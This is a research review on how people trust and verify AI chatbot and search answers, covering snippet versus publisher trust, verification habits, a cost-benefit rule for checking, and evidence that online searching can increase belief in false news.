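Someone who believes a chatbot's answer about a drug dose may be trusting the passage on the screen or the hospital named beside it. Snippet-level trust is belief in the passage as displayed, whoever published it, while source-level trust rests on a judgement of the publisher or author. No study appears to have measured both in chatbot answers. Research on ordinary search suggests that people readily believe a prominent passage, and a survey suggests that publishers' names matter to people when someone asks about them.

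A reader can trust a snippet without trusting its publisher, and vice versa. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people mostly rated cited answers without seeing who had published the sources. The student who asked Copilot about thyme trusted a page because the NHS published it, without noticing what the page was about.

People can also trust a publisher without reading laterally. *Whose Facts Win* (2026), a study of how language models choose between conflicting sources, uses two older terms for credibility. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, such as that a government website is reliable, while reputed credibility comes from what third parties report about a source. A familiar-sounding name, like that of the American College of Pediatricians, gives a source card only presumed credibility. Users can find out what third parties say about the publisher by reading laterally.

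### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could separate trust in the snippet from trust in the publisher by showing people the same passages under different publishers' names. For example, they could write one clear and one vague passage about a child's head injury, and randomly attribute each to a well-known children's hospital or an unfamiliar supplement shop. The ratings below are invented to show how three readers might respond.

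| Invented trust ratings, out of 10 | Reader who judges only the passage | Reader who judges only the publisher | Reader who uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear passage, hospital | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Clear passage, supplement shop | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Vague passage, hospital | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Vague passage, supplement shop | 4 | 3 | 3 |

All three readers give the hospital's clear passage an 8, so that rating alone isn't enough to tell why they believe it. When the shop's name replaces the hospital's, the first reader still gives the passage an 8, but the second gives it a 3 and the third a 6. Testing a group that saw no name would show whether the hospital's name had raised trust or the shop's name had lowered it.

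If ratings stayed the same whoever the publisher was, people might have missed the name or noticed it and not cared. The researchers would need to ask afterwards who had published the passage, and to know what each person already thought of the publishers. In Kattenbeck and Elsweiler's *Understanding credibility judgements for web search snippets* (2019), people took different clues from the same snippet, depending partly on their background.

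A live assistant would be a poor tool for this experiment, because the websites it cites can change from one answer to the next. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, repeatedly sent the same sets of questions about bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins to Perplexity, SearchGPT and Gemini. The cited sites varied substantially, even between rounds ten minutes apart. Researchers would have to save the answers beforehand and change only the publishers' names.

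### What people believe in a featured snippet

Google's featured snippets, which appear in a box above the other results, are simpler to study than AI answers because each one takes its text from a single page and shows that page's title and address.

Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, asked 96 people in the United Kingdom whether four medical treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag, worked. Participants answered each question before and after seeing a page of ten search results, and rated the credibility of every result on an 11-point scale. They could not open the pages, so they had to judge the results by their titles, web addresses and snippets.

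Each participant saw four kinds of results page. One had only ordinary results. The others had a featured snippet at the top that was correct, incorrect, or opposed to the participant's first answer.

| First result on the page | People with the right answer before | People with the right answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary result | 67 of 96 | 63 of 96 |
| Correct featured snippet | 58 of 96 | 72 of 96 |
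| Incorrect featured snippet | 60 of 96 | 31 of 96 |
| Featured snippet opposing the person's first answer | 58 of 96 | 52 of 96 |

An incorrect featured snippet roughly halved the number of people with the right answer. Every page had five correct and five incorrect results, so most of the results other than the snippet were correct. People's average certainty nevertheless rose from 3.36 to 4.89 out of 7.

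The paper overstates the statistical certainty of these changes. Its test values are larger than 96 people could produce, apparently because the analysis counted each person's answer ten times, once for every result on the page. After a rough correction for this, the drop after incorrect snippets is still far too large to be due to chance, and the gain after correct ones is probably real. The changes in the other two rows could easily be due to chance.

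Featured snippets also got higher credibility ratings than ordinary results in the top position, averaging 7.8 against 6.49. But the box they appear in may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers chose snippet text that answered the question directly and did not require this of the summaries for ordinary results.

Incorrect featured snippets scored 8.53 for credibility, well above the 6.83 for correct ones. Each treatment had only one correct and one incorrect featured snippet, so a few persuasive snippets could have produced this result. A few respected publishers could have too, since each snippet appeared with the title and address of its source page. The experiment therefore shows that people believed snippets they could not check, but not whether they trusted the text or the publisher.

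Bink and colleagues compared publishers, but their method was circular. They report that results from credible sources, such as the National Health Service, received an average rating of 7.67, while those from non-credible sources, such as eBay, averaged 4.98, whether or not the information was correct. They sorted pages into these groups by the participants' own average ratings, so the credible group was bound to score higher. The gap would be evidence of trust in the publisher only if an independent panel had sorted the publishers.

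### Fewer visits to the page behind the passage

In ordinary use, featured snippets make people less likely to open the page. In *Google the Gatekeeper*, Gleason, Hu and colleagues (2023) analysed 477,485 Google results pages that 1,756 people saw between April and December 2020. A browser extension recorded each page and where the person went next. The researchers then looked for pairs of identical or very similar queries where only one had produced a featured snippet.

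Across 3,330 such pairs, a featured snippet at the top reduced the share of pages that led to a click by 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.9). Direct answers, such as dictionary definitions and sports scores, reduced it by 12.1 points, although that estimate comes from only 345 pairs. Overall, 52.5% of the results pages in the study led to a click. The matching makes these figures more credible than a simple comparison, which would have put the drop for direct answers at 37 points, mostly because people ask for definitions and scores when they want nothing more.

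People also stayed on the results page 3.7 seconds longer when it had a featured snippet, perhaps because they were reading the snippet. AI Overviews may make readers depend even more on what the results page shows, since Chapekis and colleagues found that people rarely open the pages the overviews cite.

Researchers cannot tell from clicks alone whether people trusted the snippet or its publisher. Someone may stay on the results page because the passage sounds right, because it came from a hospital, because they trust Google, or because the question no longer seems worth the effort. Gleason and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by McMahon, Johnson and Hecht in which people named Google as the source of information boxes that drew on Wikipedia. Those people may have been judging Google as the publisher instead of Wikipedia.

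### Judging the publisher without a passage

In *Investigating the Effects of Google's Search Engine Result Page*, Lurie and Mustafaraj (2018) asked people to judge publishers rather than the passages Bink's participants judged. They interviewed 30 undergraduates aged 18 to 22, who searched Google for three unfamiliar American news outlets and decided from the results page alone whether each was credible.

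| News outlet | Credible | Not credible |
|---|---|---|
| The Durango Herald, a local newspaper in Colorado | 21 | 9 |
| The Tennessean, Nashville's main daily newspaper | 23 | 7 |
| The Christian Times, an online religious newspaper | 0 | 30 |

The students relied heavily on the Knowledge Panel, a box in which Google summarises facts about an organisation, often from Wikipedia. The Tennessean's panel listed three Pulitzer Prize nominations, which many students found persuasive. Seven still rejected the newspaper, four of them at least partly because they distrusted local journalism. Lurie and Mustafaraj suspect these seven did not know what a Pulitzer Prize was for.

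All 30 students rejected the Christian Times, largely because of a mix-up with a defunct fake-news site that had a very similar name. Google's results for the real outlet included fact-checks of the fake one, and a CBS News article listed the real outlet's address among fake news sites. Nine students also said the word "Christian" in the name made the outlet seem less credible to them, mainly because it suggested bias.

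People can therefore misplace their trust in a source even when they look for outside information about it. The students began as lateral readers do, but the information they found was partly wrong and they lacked the background to interpret it. For example, 90% had not heard of Snopes, the fact-checking site that appeared first in the results for the Christian Times. Some also thought news outlets wrote their own Knowledge Panels, which would make a panel no more independent than an "About us" page.

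These students were told to investigate and had several minutes to do so, so they paid far more attention to publishers than most people do. The sample was also limited to students, the large majority of them female, and Google has since changed its results pages. Rothschild, Lurie and Mustafaraj (2019), in *How the Interplay of Google and Wikipedia Affects Perceptions*, again found that Knowledge Panels seemed important when people judged news sources from a results page.

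People do not always use information about publishers when it is available. Google added the features "About this result" and "More about this page" to help people evaluate unfamiliar websites. Wang, De Jesus Sanchez and colleagues (*Assessing Google Search's New Features in Supporting Credibility judgments of Unknown Websites*, 2023) found that participants were mostly unaware of these features or did not use them.

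### Publisher names in AI answers

The closest evidence on publisher names in AI answers is an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom for AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports that trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the cited source, around 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it.

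Reeves concludes that a trusted news brand makes people trust the answer more. That is plausible, but the survey found only a correlation. People who trust news organisations may also trust AI more, or be more likely to agree with what those organisations publish. AOP also has an interest in showing that AI companies benefit from its members' names.

The 25% for neutral sources is hard to reconcile with experimental results. Ding's participants gave high trust ratings even to answers with no citation. The scales are different, but people who believe an answer only when they trust its publisher should have given much lower ratings. A likely explanation is that Ipsos had to ask about the source, which made people think about a name they might otherwise have ignored. In another article on the survey, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026), Reeves writes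 that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Most of the others would have only the publisher's name to judge by.

Experiments have come close to the crossed design. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), people judged comments labeled as coming from a human, an AI system or a combination of the two. Some of the comments contained faulty reasoning. Among the 415 people who correctly identified the label they had seen, trust averaged 3.69 for the human label, 2.88 for the AI label and 2.71 with no label. A label describing the author can therefore change how much people trust a text.

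Faulty reasoning lowered people's confidence significantly only when there was no label. This might mean that labels distract people from the argument, but the overall test of whether the effect of faulty reasoning depended on the label was not significant (p = .109). A label such as "human" is also much vaguer than the name of a newspaper, which people may already have strong opinions about.

The kind of question probably matters too. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) compared several ways of explaining an AI answer and found that attributing it to sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored the sources when a question was subjective. Some also overlooked the explanations when they felt confident in their own knowledge, which suggests they judged the passage by whether it matched what they already believed.

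People may trust the assistant itself. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants' ratings of social media news headlines depended strongly on whether ChatGPT had labelled them accurate. The study didn't test chatbot answers, but its result raises a problem for the crossed experiment. Someone who trusts ChatGPT to choose good sources might give the hospital and the supplement shop the same rating, as would a reader who judged only the passage. Researchers could separate the two by showing some participants the same text without saying that an assistant had produced it.

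An answer can also appeal to authority without linking to anything. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot replies and the messages that users sent next. Where users were responding to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked, 31.9% of the replies invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% contained a full web address. The chat records may have lost some links that users saw, so the real gap could be smaller. An assistant that writes "according to the agency's official notice" gives the reader a reason to trust the answer because of its source, but no page to open. The logs contain no trust ratings, so they cannot show whether such phrases increase trust.

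*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) noted that little work existed on how people use sources in chatbot answers. Researchers have done more since, but apparently no experiment from 2025 or 2026 changes the publisher's name while keeping the AI answer the same.

The safest inference is that readers who never see a cited source's publisher cannot be basing their belief in the answer on a judgement of that publisher. Their belief must come from the passage, the assistant or the mere presence of a citation. This probably applies to most answers that cite sources only by number. It may apply to fewer answers when source cards are always in view, as in He and Liu's footer and sidebar, but nobody has measured how often readers notice the names on the cards.

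Publishers' names probably affect trust when people notice them, as the survey and the labelling experiment suggest. That can help readers when an assistant represents its source correctly, but a respected name can also make a claim more believable when the source doesn't support it.

### Who gets the blame for an assistant's mistake

Public broadcasters worry about the opposite effect, in which an assistant's mistake damages the publisher it cites. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The EBU concluded that the assistants routinely misrepresented news content.

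In Ipsos research commissioned by the BBC, 42% of people said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained an error, the EBU and BBC reported. Ipsos' *AI Grows Up* reports that people divided the blame among the AI assistant, the government, regulators and the news sources themselves. People in every age group held the cited source at least partly responsible, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

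These answers suggest that many people treat an AI summary as partly the work of the publisher it names. Judging a source this way can easily be unfair. Suppose the Google overview about a child's bumped head had cited a children's hospital. If the parent later learned that the unsupported instruction to keep her child awake was wrong, she might have blamed the hospital for advice it had not given.

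The 42% figure is what people expected of themselves, so the real loss of trust could be much smaller. To lose trust in a publisher, someone has to discover the error and remember whose name was beside it. Li and Aral's participants barely reacted to bad links, and most readers never open a source. People who do discover an error may not find out who made it. Publishers also make mistakes, and an assistant that accurately repeats one gives the reader a good reason to trust that publisher less. The reader can tell whether the publisher or the assistant made the error by opening the cited page, unless the publisher has since corrected it.

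## Who checks an answer, and where they go to check it

Almost all chatbot users say they check the answers at least sometimes. When researchers recorded people's browsing in an experiment, some participants looked elsewhere after every answer and others never did. Those who looked elsewhere hardly ever used the chatbot's own links.

### What people say they do

In May 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. According to *When Should I Trust This?*, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

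The questionnaire asked how often people took each of seven steps, from looking up more information online to talking to a friend, but not how often they checked answers overall. The 94.7% therefore apparently includes anyone who ever takes even one of those steps.

The most common steps were looking up more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people online had said about the topic. The least common were comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was. YouGov also asked people why they double-checked and let them choose several reasons. Of those asked, 58.5% said they wanted accurate information for themselves, 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing it on, 39.8% were testing the AI, and 38.9% checked when the subject was important or high stakes.

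Agreement with "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" averaged 3.41 on a five-point scale. Respondents were close to neutral (3.12) on a statement that they fact-checked only when information seemed obviously false, a habit that would miss plausible errors. Although 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge accuracy, participants in the paper's experiment rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones.

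In the survey behind *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), only 8.5% of respondents said they rarely check answers. Respondents often described checking as routine rather than a sign of distrust. The triggers they mentioned most were mathematical errors and made-up references.

### Why people accept answers they know may be wrong

Many people check little because they have decided that an imperfect answer is good enough. Nick Hagar of Northwestern University and colleagues interviewed 20 people who use AI to find news, and all 20 preferred it to going directly to a publisher. "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect," Hagar said in *AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), but most considered the convenience worth it for most purposes.

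This can be a sensible trade-off. The interviewees used chatbots to get an overview of a topic but still went to established outlets for deeper research or high-stakes stories. Their use of citations was harder to defend. They scanned the sources for names such as CNN, often without clicking. Some called trust a "transitive property", meaning that if they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI that cited it. That reasoning fails whenever the assistant cites CNN for something CNN did not report.

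Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Action, Ease & Personalization*, describe similar reasoning among 53 regular chatbot users in India and the United States. The interviewees shared their screens so the researchers could watch them use chatbots. One American saw no need to check answers because "you can always double check if you want to". Well over half recalled getting inaccurate information at least once, but few could describe a particular case, and nobody had given up chatbots because of it.

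These interviewees checked mainly when an answer felt wrong or contradicted what they believed, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. An Indian interviewee, for example, checked whether ChatGPT's answers about gold prices matched their own thinking. An American who wanted to know their rights when immigration agents were active nearby moved between ChatGPT, Gemini and pages from law firms.

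Judging an answer by whether it feels right can work for people who know the subject. One interviewee noticed that a chatbot had supplied last year's college football schedule, and another saw that every article it linked was out of date. Both already followed the topic closely. Someone asking about an unfamiliar drug lacks that knowledge, and a wrong answer that agrees with what they already believe will feel right.

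In these interviews, people most often checked an answer by putting the same question to a second chatbot, one of the least common methods in the YouGov survey. The interviewees were keen users, some with accounts on several chatbots, so the survey probably better reflects how most people check. Other interviewees searched the web, asked someone they trusted, or told the chatbot to use only "verified" sources. A few followed the links to see whether the sources matched the answer.

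Some people also use chatbots to investigate publishers. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of an annual survey by a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, found that 33% of people who get news from chatbots ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. This is the closest survey result here to lateral reading, because the user is asking who is behind the information. But the reply is also written by AI and may itself need checking.

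### Reported and observed checking

People report clicking on sources far more often than browsing records show. In summer 2025, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked people in six countries about AI-written answers in search results. Of those who had seen one in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. People aged 18 to 24 were more likely than those over 55 to say they clicked often.

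In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 42% of people who used chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through to the original news source, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The share among all respondents was only 4%, because most did not use chatbots for news.

| | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Chatbot users who verify answers some of the time (*When Should I Trust This?*) | 94.7% |
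| | People who always or often click links in AI search answers (Reuters Institute, 2025) | 33% |
| | People who use chatbots for news and always or often click through to the source (GIJN) | 42% |
| Observed | Visits to Google results with an AI Overview that led to a cited source (Chapekis and colleagues) | 1% |
| | Citation clicks per 100 searches with an AI Overview (Agarwal and Sen) | Just under 3 |

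The 94.7% and 1% figures differ mostly because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of visits. Someone who checks one answer in fifty counts toward the 94.7% but produces almost no clicks. People can also check an answer without opening a citation, by searching again or asking a colleague, and those checks would not appear in the click data.

Neither explanation fits the Reuters Institute's 33% as well, because the institute asked about clicking links, and about doing it often. Even if "often" meant only one answer in five and everyone else never clicked, there would be between six and seven clicks per 100 answers, assuming people saw similar numbers of AI answers. That is at least twice what Agarwal and Sen observed, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's description of its results as broadly in line with browsing data. Some respondents may have counted clicks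 on ordinary search results. Others probably overestimated how often they click, or gave the answer that sounded more responsible.

People who click a chatbot's links are not always checking its answer. Of those who click through to news sources, 51% told the Reuters Institute that they did so for more detail, 44% to verify the facts and 43% to check the source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. People could evidently give more than one reason. Users of search engines and social media were less likely to mention verification, perhaps because links there usually lead to the story itself, with no AI-written answer to verify.

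### Who checked when half the answers were wrong

*The Decision to Verify* describes an experiment that recorded where people went to check a chatbot's answers. The researchers recruited 199 people through Prolific and gave each six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with the chatbot's answer, which included working links. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on and then say which option the chatbot had chosen, so nearly all of them must have read its answer. They earned a bonus of £0.10 per question.

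The researchers chose the questions to be hard for chatbots. One asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the wrong one was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which spreads disease but doesn't eat people. The researchers generally took the wrong answers from the most common misleading ones in search results.

Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button for Google results, or use any other site or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, and the researchers separated AI pages, such as other chatbots and AI summaries, from other pages.

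Most people visited at least one non-AI page either for every one of the six questions (82 people) or for none of them (63 people). The other 54 did so for only some questions. A Google results page apparently counted as a visit, so some of the 82 may have read only the snippets.

The researchers detected no difference in how often participants checked right and wrong answers (p = .922 for non-AI pages). They had edited the answers to look alike, so participants had little basis for telling them apart unless they knew the subject, and most said they did not. Participants were more likely to visit a non-AI page if they thought the question was difficult for the chatbot.

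People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit non-AI pages and somewhat less likely to visit other AI sources, but more likely to send the same chatbot another message. Someone who doubts an answer and asks the chatbot to confirm it may get the same mistake again.

The researchers conclude that existing trust drives the decision to check. That is plausible, but they measured trust after the task, when anyone who had checked carefully would have found that the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Checking could therefore also have lowered trust. The ratings of how difficult each question was for the chatbot have the same problem, because participants gave them after answering.

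In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, by contrast, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. People who like an answer may click to read more about the subject. People who distrust AI answers may skip them and go straight to the ordinary results, which would not count as clicking through. The institute also suggests that seeing a source agree with the answer could build trust. The claim that trusting people check less therefore needs to distinguish verifying an answer from reading further.

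Participants' accounts of their checking did not closely match their browsing. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, and 33 said they always checked. Yet only 54 people visited non-AI pages some of the time, while 82 did so every time. Some of those who described checking conditionally may have varied in their use of AI sources, but others probably mistook a fixed habit for a judgement about each answer. Participants therefore checked more consistently than they said, whereas in everyday searching people check less consistently than they say.

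### Where they went

Participants visited roughly 2,000 non-AI pages, and only 1% of those, about 20, were pages the chatbot had linked. The chatbot gave almost 1,200 answers, so participants visited between one and three linked pages per 100 answers, allowing for rounding. People opened citations at a similar rate in Agarwal and Sen's study of ordinary Google searches.

The similarity is striking because these participants were far more active than ordinary searchers, visiting a non-AI page after about 55% of answers. People who rarely click citations can therefore still do a good deal of checking, at least when they have a reason to check and an easy way to do it.

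The design made this pattern more likely, because a button beside the chatbot opened a new tab with search results for the question already loaded. The researchers intended the button to encourage fact-checking. Following a citation was no easier and led to just one page. People also knew they were answering quiz questions with right answers, and many potential participants left the study when they learned they had to install the extension, so the 55% is not an estimate of how often people check at home.

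Using a search engine is a step towards lateral reading because it brings in pages that the chatbot did not choose. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, and they sometimes preferred search results that agreed with each other over the chatbot's answer. However, pages that copy the same error can agree without providing independent evidence. The researchers recorded web addresses but did not assess the pages' credibility or report whether anyone looked up a publisher.

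### Which habits went with right answers

Visiting more non-AI pages had no detectable relation to accuracy. This result may not hold for other questions. The wrong answers to these questions were common in search results, so an ordinary search could easily turn up a page that supported the chatbot's mistake.

People who visited more AI sources answered more questions correctly, and the researchers suggest that consulting another AI tool could be a good way to check an answer. Their further analysis gives less support for this advice. It compared people who used other AI sources more overall with people who used them less, and separately compared questions on which the same person used them more or less than usual.

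Participants who consulted more AI sources did better than those who consulted fewer, but individual participants did no better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. People who consult several AI tools may simply be better at such tasks. The study could also have missed a modest benefit, because 59% of participants never visited another AI source and so added no information to the comparison within individuals.

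The benefit also appeared mainly when the first chatbot was right. Using other AI sources was then associated with giving the right answer (p = .019), but when the chatbot was wrong, the association was weaker and not significant (p = .329). A second AI may have reassured people about correct answers more than it exposed mistakes. If both systems find the same misleading pages, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

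People who knew more about how chatbots work, as judged by their familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model", did not check more often. But they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found. People with higher trust were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if they tended to accept its answers.

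The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. About half the participants saw a warm version that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional words, and the rest saw a neutral version of the same answers. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked. But when the chatbot was wrong, people who saw the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer (p = .030).

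The evidence does not fully support the researchers' claim that this is a subconscious effect that appears when people face conflicting information. The estimated effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right (p = .057), so warmth may have made people slightly more agreeable in general. With all the answers combined, the effect was not significant (p = .077), and people with the warm chatbot were not significantly less accurate. Because Prolific users were randomly assigned to a tone, this part of the study can test cause and effect, unlike the results on trust, but it needs repeating with more people.

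### When a check is worth the effort

Nobody can check everything, so failing to check is not always a mistake. A simple rule can show when a check is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on the wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. A check pays for itself on average when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

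The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors. If 10% of answers are wrong, a reader catches one error per 12.5 checks on average (1 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80)), so checking is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than 12.5 minutes. If 1% of answers are wrong, catching one error takes 125 checks, so a mistake would have to waste more than 125 minutes.

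| Chance that the answer is wrong | Chance that a check reveals the error | Checks needed to find one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 12.5 |
| 10% | 40% | 25 |
| 1% | 80% | 125 |
| 1% | 40% | 250 |

For example, a wrong closing time for a museum might waste an hour, so a one-minute check would be worthwhile if 10% of answers were wrong but not if 1% were. A wrong dose of a blood-pressure drug could do so much harm that checking would be worthwhile at either rate.

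The chance of catching an error depends on where the reader looks. Opening the cited page and looking up its publisher catch different kinds of error. Asking another chatbot is quick, but it is less likely to reveal an error if both rely on the same pages. An 80% chance of catching an error is therefore optimistic for many quick checks.

Checking can also lead someone to reject a right answer. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer even when it was correct. In the example with a 1% error rate, 1,000 checks would catch eight errors. But if each check of a right answer had just a 2% chance of misleading the reader, they would also replace about 20 right answers with wrong ones. The reader would be better off not checking unless they could find a more reliable source.

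### What happens as assistants improve

The rule implies that people should check fewer answers as error rates fall, which need not leave them worse informed. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and someone who checks them all catches eight of the ten errors and believes the other two. If the error rate fell to 1%, the same person could stop checking and believe only one error, but at 3% they would believe three. In this example, people who stop checking have fewer false beliefs than before only if the error rate falls below 2%.

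Readers do not know the error rate for the question in front of them. An assistant that is right 99% of the time overall may still do badly on obscure or recent topics. People learn little from mistakes they never discover. As the error rate falls, even careful people will discover fewer, and checking is easy to give up when it rarely turns up an error. Someone who checks five answers a day would find an error every two or three days at a 10% error rate, but only about once in 25 days at 1%.

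Regular users seem to check less. In a UK survey by Ipsos for the publishers' association AOP, around a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode about once a month said they stopped at its answer, against almost 40% of daily users. Reeves argues that familiarity makes users complacent. But a single survey cannot show whether people changed as they used AI Mode more, or whether those who were satisfied with its answers became daily users. Daily users may also have learned, correctly, that AI Mode is reliable enough for the questions they ask.

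The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. The researchers behind *The Decision to Verify* first planned to use questions from an earlier collection that two search-equipped models had both answered badly. Newer models answered most of these correctly, so the researchers kept one and wrote the other five themselves, looking for cases where sources disagree or a small detail changes the answer. If models stop making the simpler errors first, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that a quick search seems to confirm. If the error rate fell to 1% and the chance of catching an error fell from 80% to 40%, finding one error would take 250 checks on average.

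This makes the stakes a better guide than suspicion to when an answer needs checking, at least for most readers. People usually know what they are about to do with an answer, even when they cannot tell whether it is right, and many already check more when a mistake would have serious consequences. A mistake can also harm others, so someone about to post medical advice to a large group has more reason to check it than someone who reads the same answer out of curiosity.

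## Whether looking elsewhere corrects a wrong answer

Searching for more information can strengthen a false belief. In five experiments, Americans who searched online about false news stories became more likely to believe them. Experiments on AI answers are somewhat more encouraging. In one, people who opened an answer's sources were right more often, but even they missed most of the chatbot's mistakes.

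### Searching about false news stories

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested the common advice to look up a suspicious story. They took popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and, in most of the experiments, sent them to participants within two or three days of publication. Participants judged whether each article's central claim was true, was false or misleading, or was impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers, usually five per article, judged the same claims, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as the right answer.

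In the first and fifth experiments, the researchers randomly chose who would be told to search before judging an article. In the other three, each person judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching changed the share of people who rated an article true.

| Experiment | Dates | Comparison | False or misleading stories | True stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
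| 1 | Nov 2019 to Jan 2020 | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Nov 2019 to Feb 2020 | Before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Mar to Apr 2020 | Same articles as in 2, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | May to June 2020 | Before and after, COVID-19 stories only | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | July to Nov 2021 | Separate groups, Google only | +10.7 | +15 |

In the first four experiments, roughly a third of people believed the false stories without searching, and searching raised that share by about a fifth. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had called a false story false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. Waiting a few months, by which time fact-checks should have been easier to find, made little difference.

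The before-and-after experiments are weaker evidence because nobody judged an article twice without searching in between, and some people may change their answer simply because they are asked again. The randomised experiments avoid this problem but have others. The first experiment's result is only just significant (p = .037), and in the fifth, 62% of the people assigned to search dropped out, against 20% of the comparison group. The results of all five experiments are in the same direction, which is more convincing than any single result.

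The effect was also weaker for stories that the fact-checkers most agreed were false. The findings therefore apply better to misleading or disputed stories than to obvious fabrications.

Searching also raised belief in true stories. In both randomised experiments, it raised belief in true stories more than in false ones, so people may have become more willing to believe whatever they looked up without getting worse at telling true from false. In the before-and-after experiments, belief in false stories rose more. Searching did not reduce belief in false stories in either type of experiment, although that is why people are usually advised to do it.

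### What the searches turned up

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results that people saw. Aslett and colleagues graded the results with scores from NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100, and treated sites that scored below 60 as unreliable. Of the people who searched about a false story, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true story.

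People who searched were more likely than non-searchers to believe a false story if at least a tenth of their results came from unreliable sites. If all their results came from sites scoring above 85, they believed it about as often as non-searchers (p = .93), so even good results did not seem to correct the false belief. Reliable pages on the topic may not have mentioned the false claim, and fact-checkers never examine most false stories. However, people chose their own search terms, so those who got good results may have differed from the others in ways that also affected what they believed.

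The wording of a query strongly affected whether it returned unreliable sites. One story warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so searching for it led to the sites that did. Researchers call a search term like this, for which little reliable material exists, a data void.

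About 9% of all queries were just the article's headline or web address, and people with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way. Of these copied queries about false stories, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Excluding the original article from the results narrowed the gap to 57% versus 18%. But because copying was uncommon, it accounted for only about a quarter of the queries that returned an unreliable site.

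The same thing could happen when someone asks a chatbot about a story, because assistants take many of their search terms from the conversation. A user who asks whether an engineered famine is coming may send the assistant to sites that use the phrase "engineered famine." The experiments ended a year before ChatGPT appeared, so they did not test this.

Searching can also reduce belief in misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos and their speakers as less credible after searching the internet. Their ratings of the content fell by about a third of a standard deviation. The subject alone cannot explain the difference from Aslett's results, since Aslett's fourth experiment also dealt with COVID-19. But these viewers doubted the videos before they searched and may have looked for reasons to reject them.

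### Searching for the claim and investigating the publisher

Nieman Lab contrasted Aslett's findings with the advice of media-literacy advocates to open new tabs and look for confirmation or debunking. The findings count against telling people simply to search, but much less against lateral reading as the professional fact checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study practised it, because Aslett's participants had a different task.

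Aslett and colleagues told participants to search by keyword for evidence about the article's central claim from another source. Participants were to use the best evidence they could find or, if they found nothing they trusted, the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". The main instructions did not ask them to find out who ran the original site. A reader who searches for "engineered famine" may find five sites repeating the story, but could learn by searching for the original site's name that it has a record of making things up.

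The researchers acknowledge that courses on lateral reading teach much more than this, and they call for further tests of such teaching. Their results are therefore weak evidence about trained readers, and more relevant to the many people who have only heard that they should look things up. In an exploratory analysis, people in the comparison group who searched without being told to were also more likely to believe false stories, but they had chosen to search and may have differed from the others to begin with.

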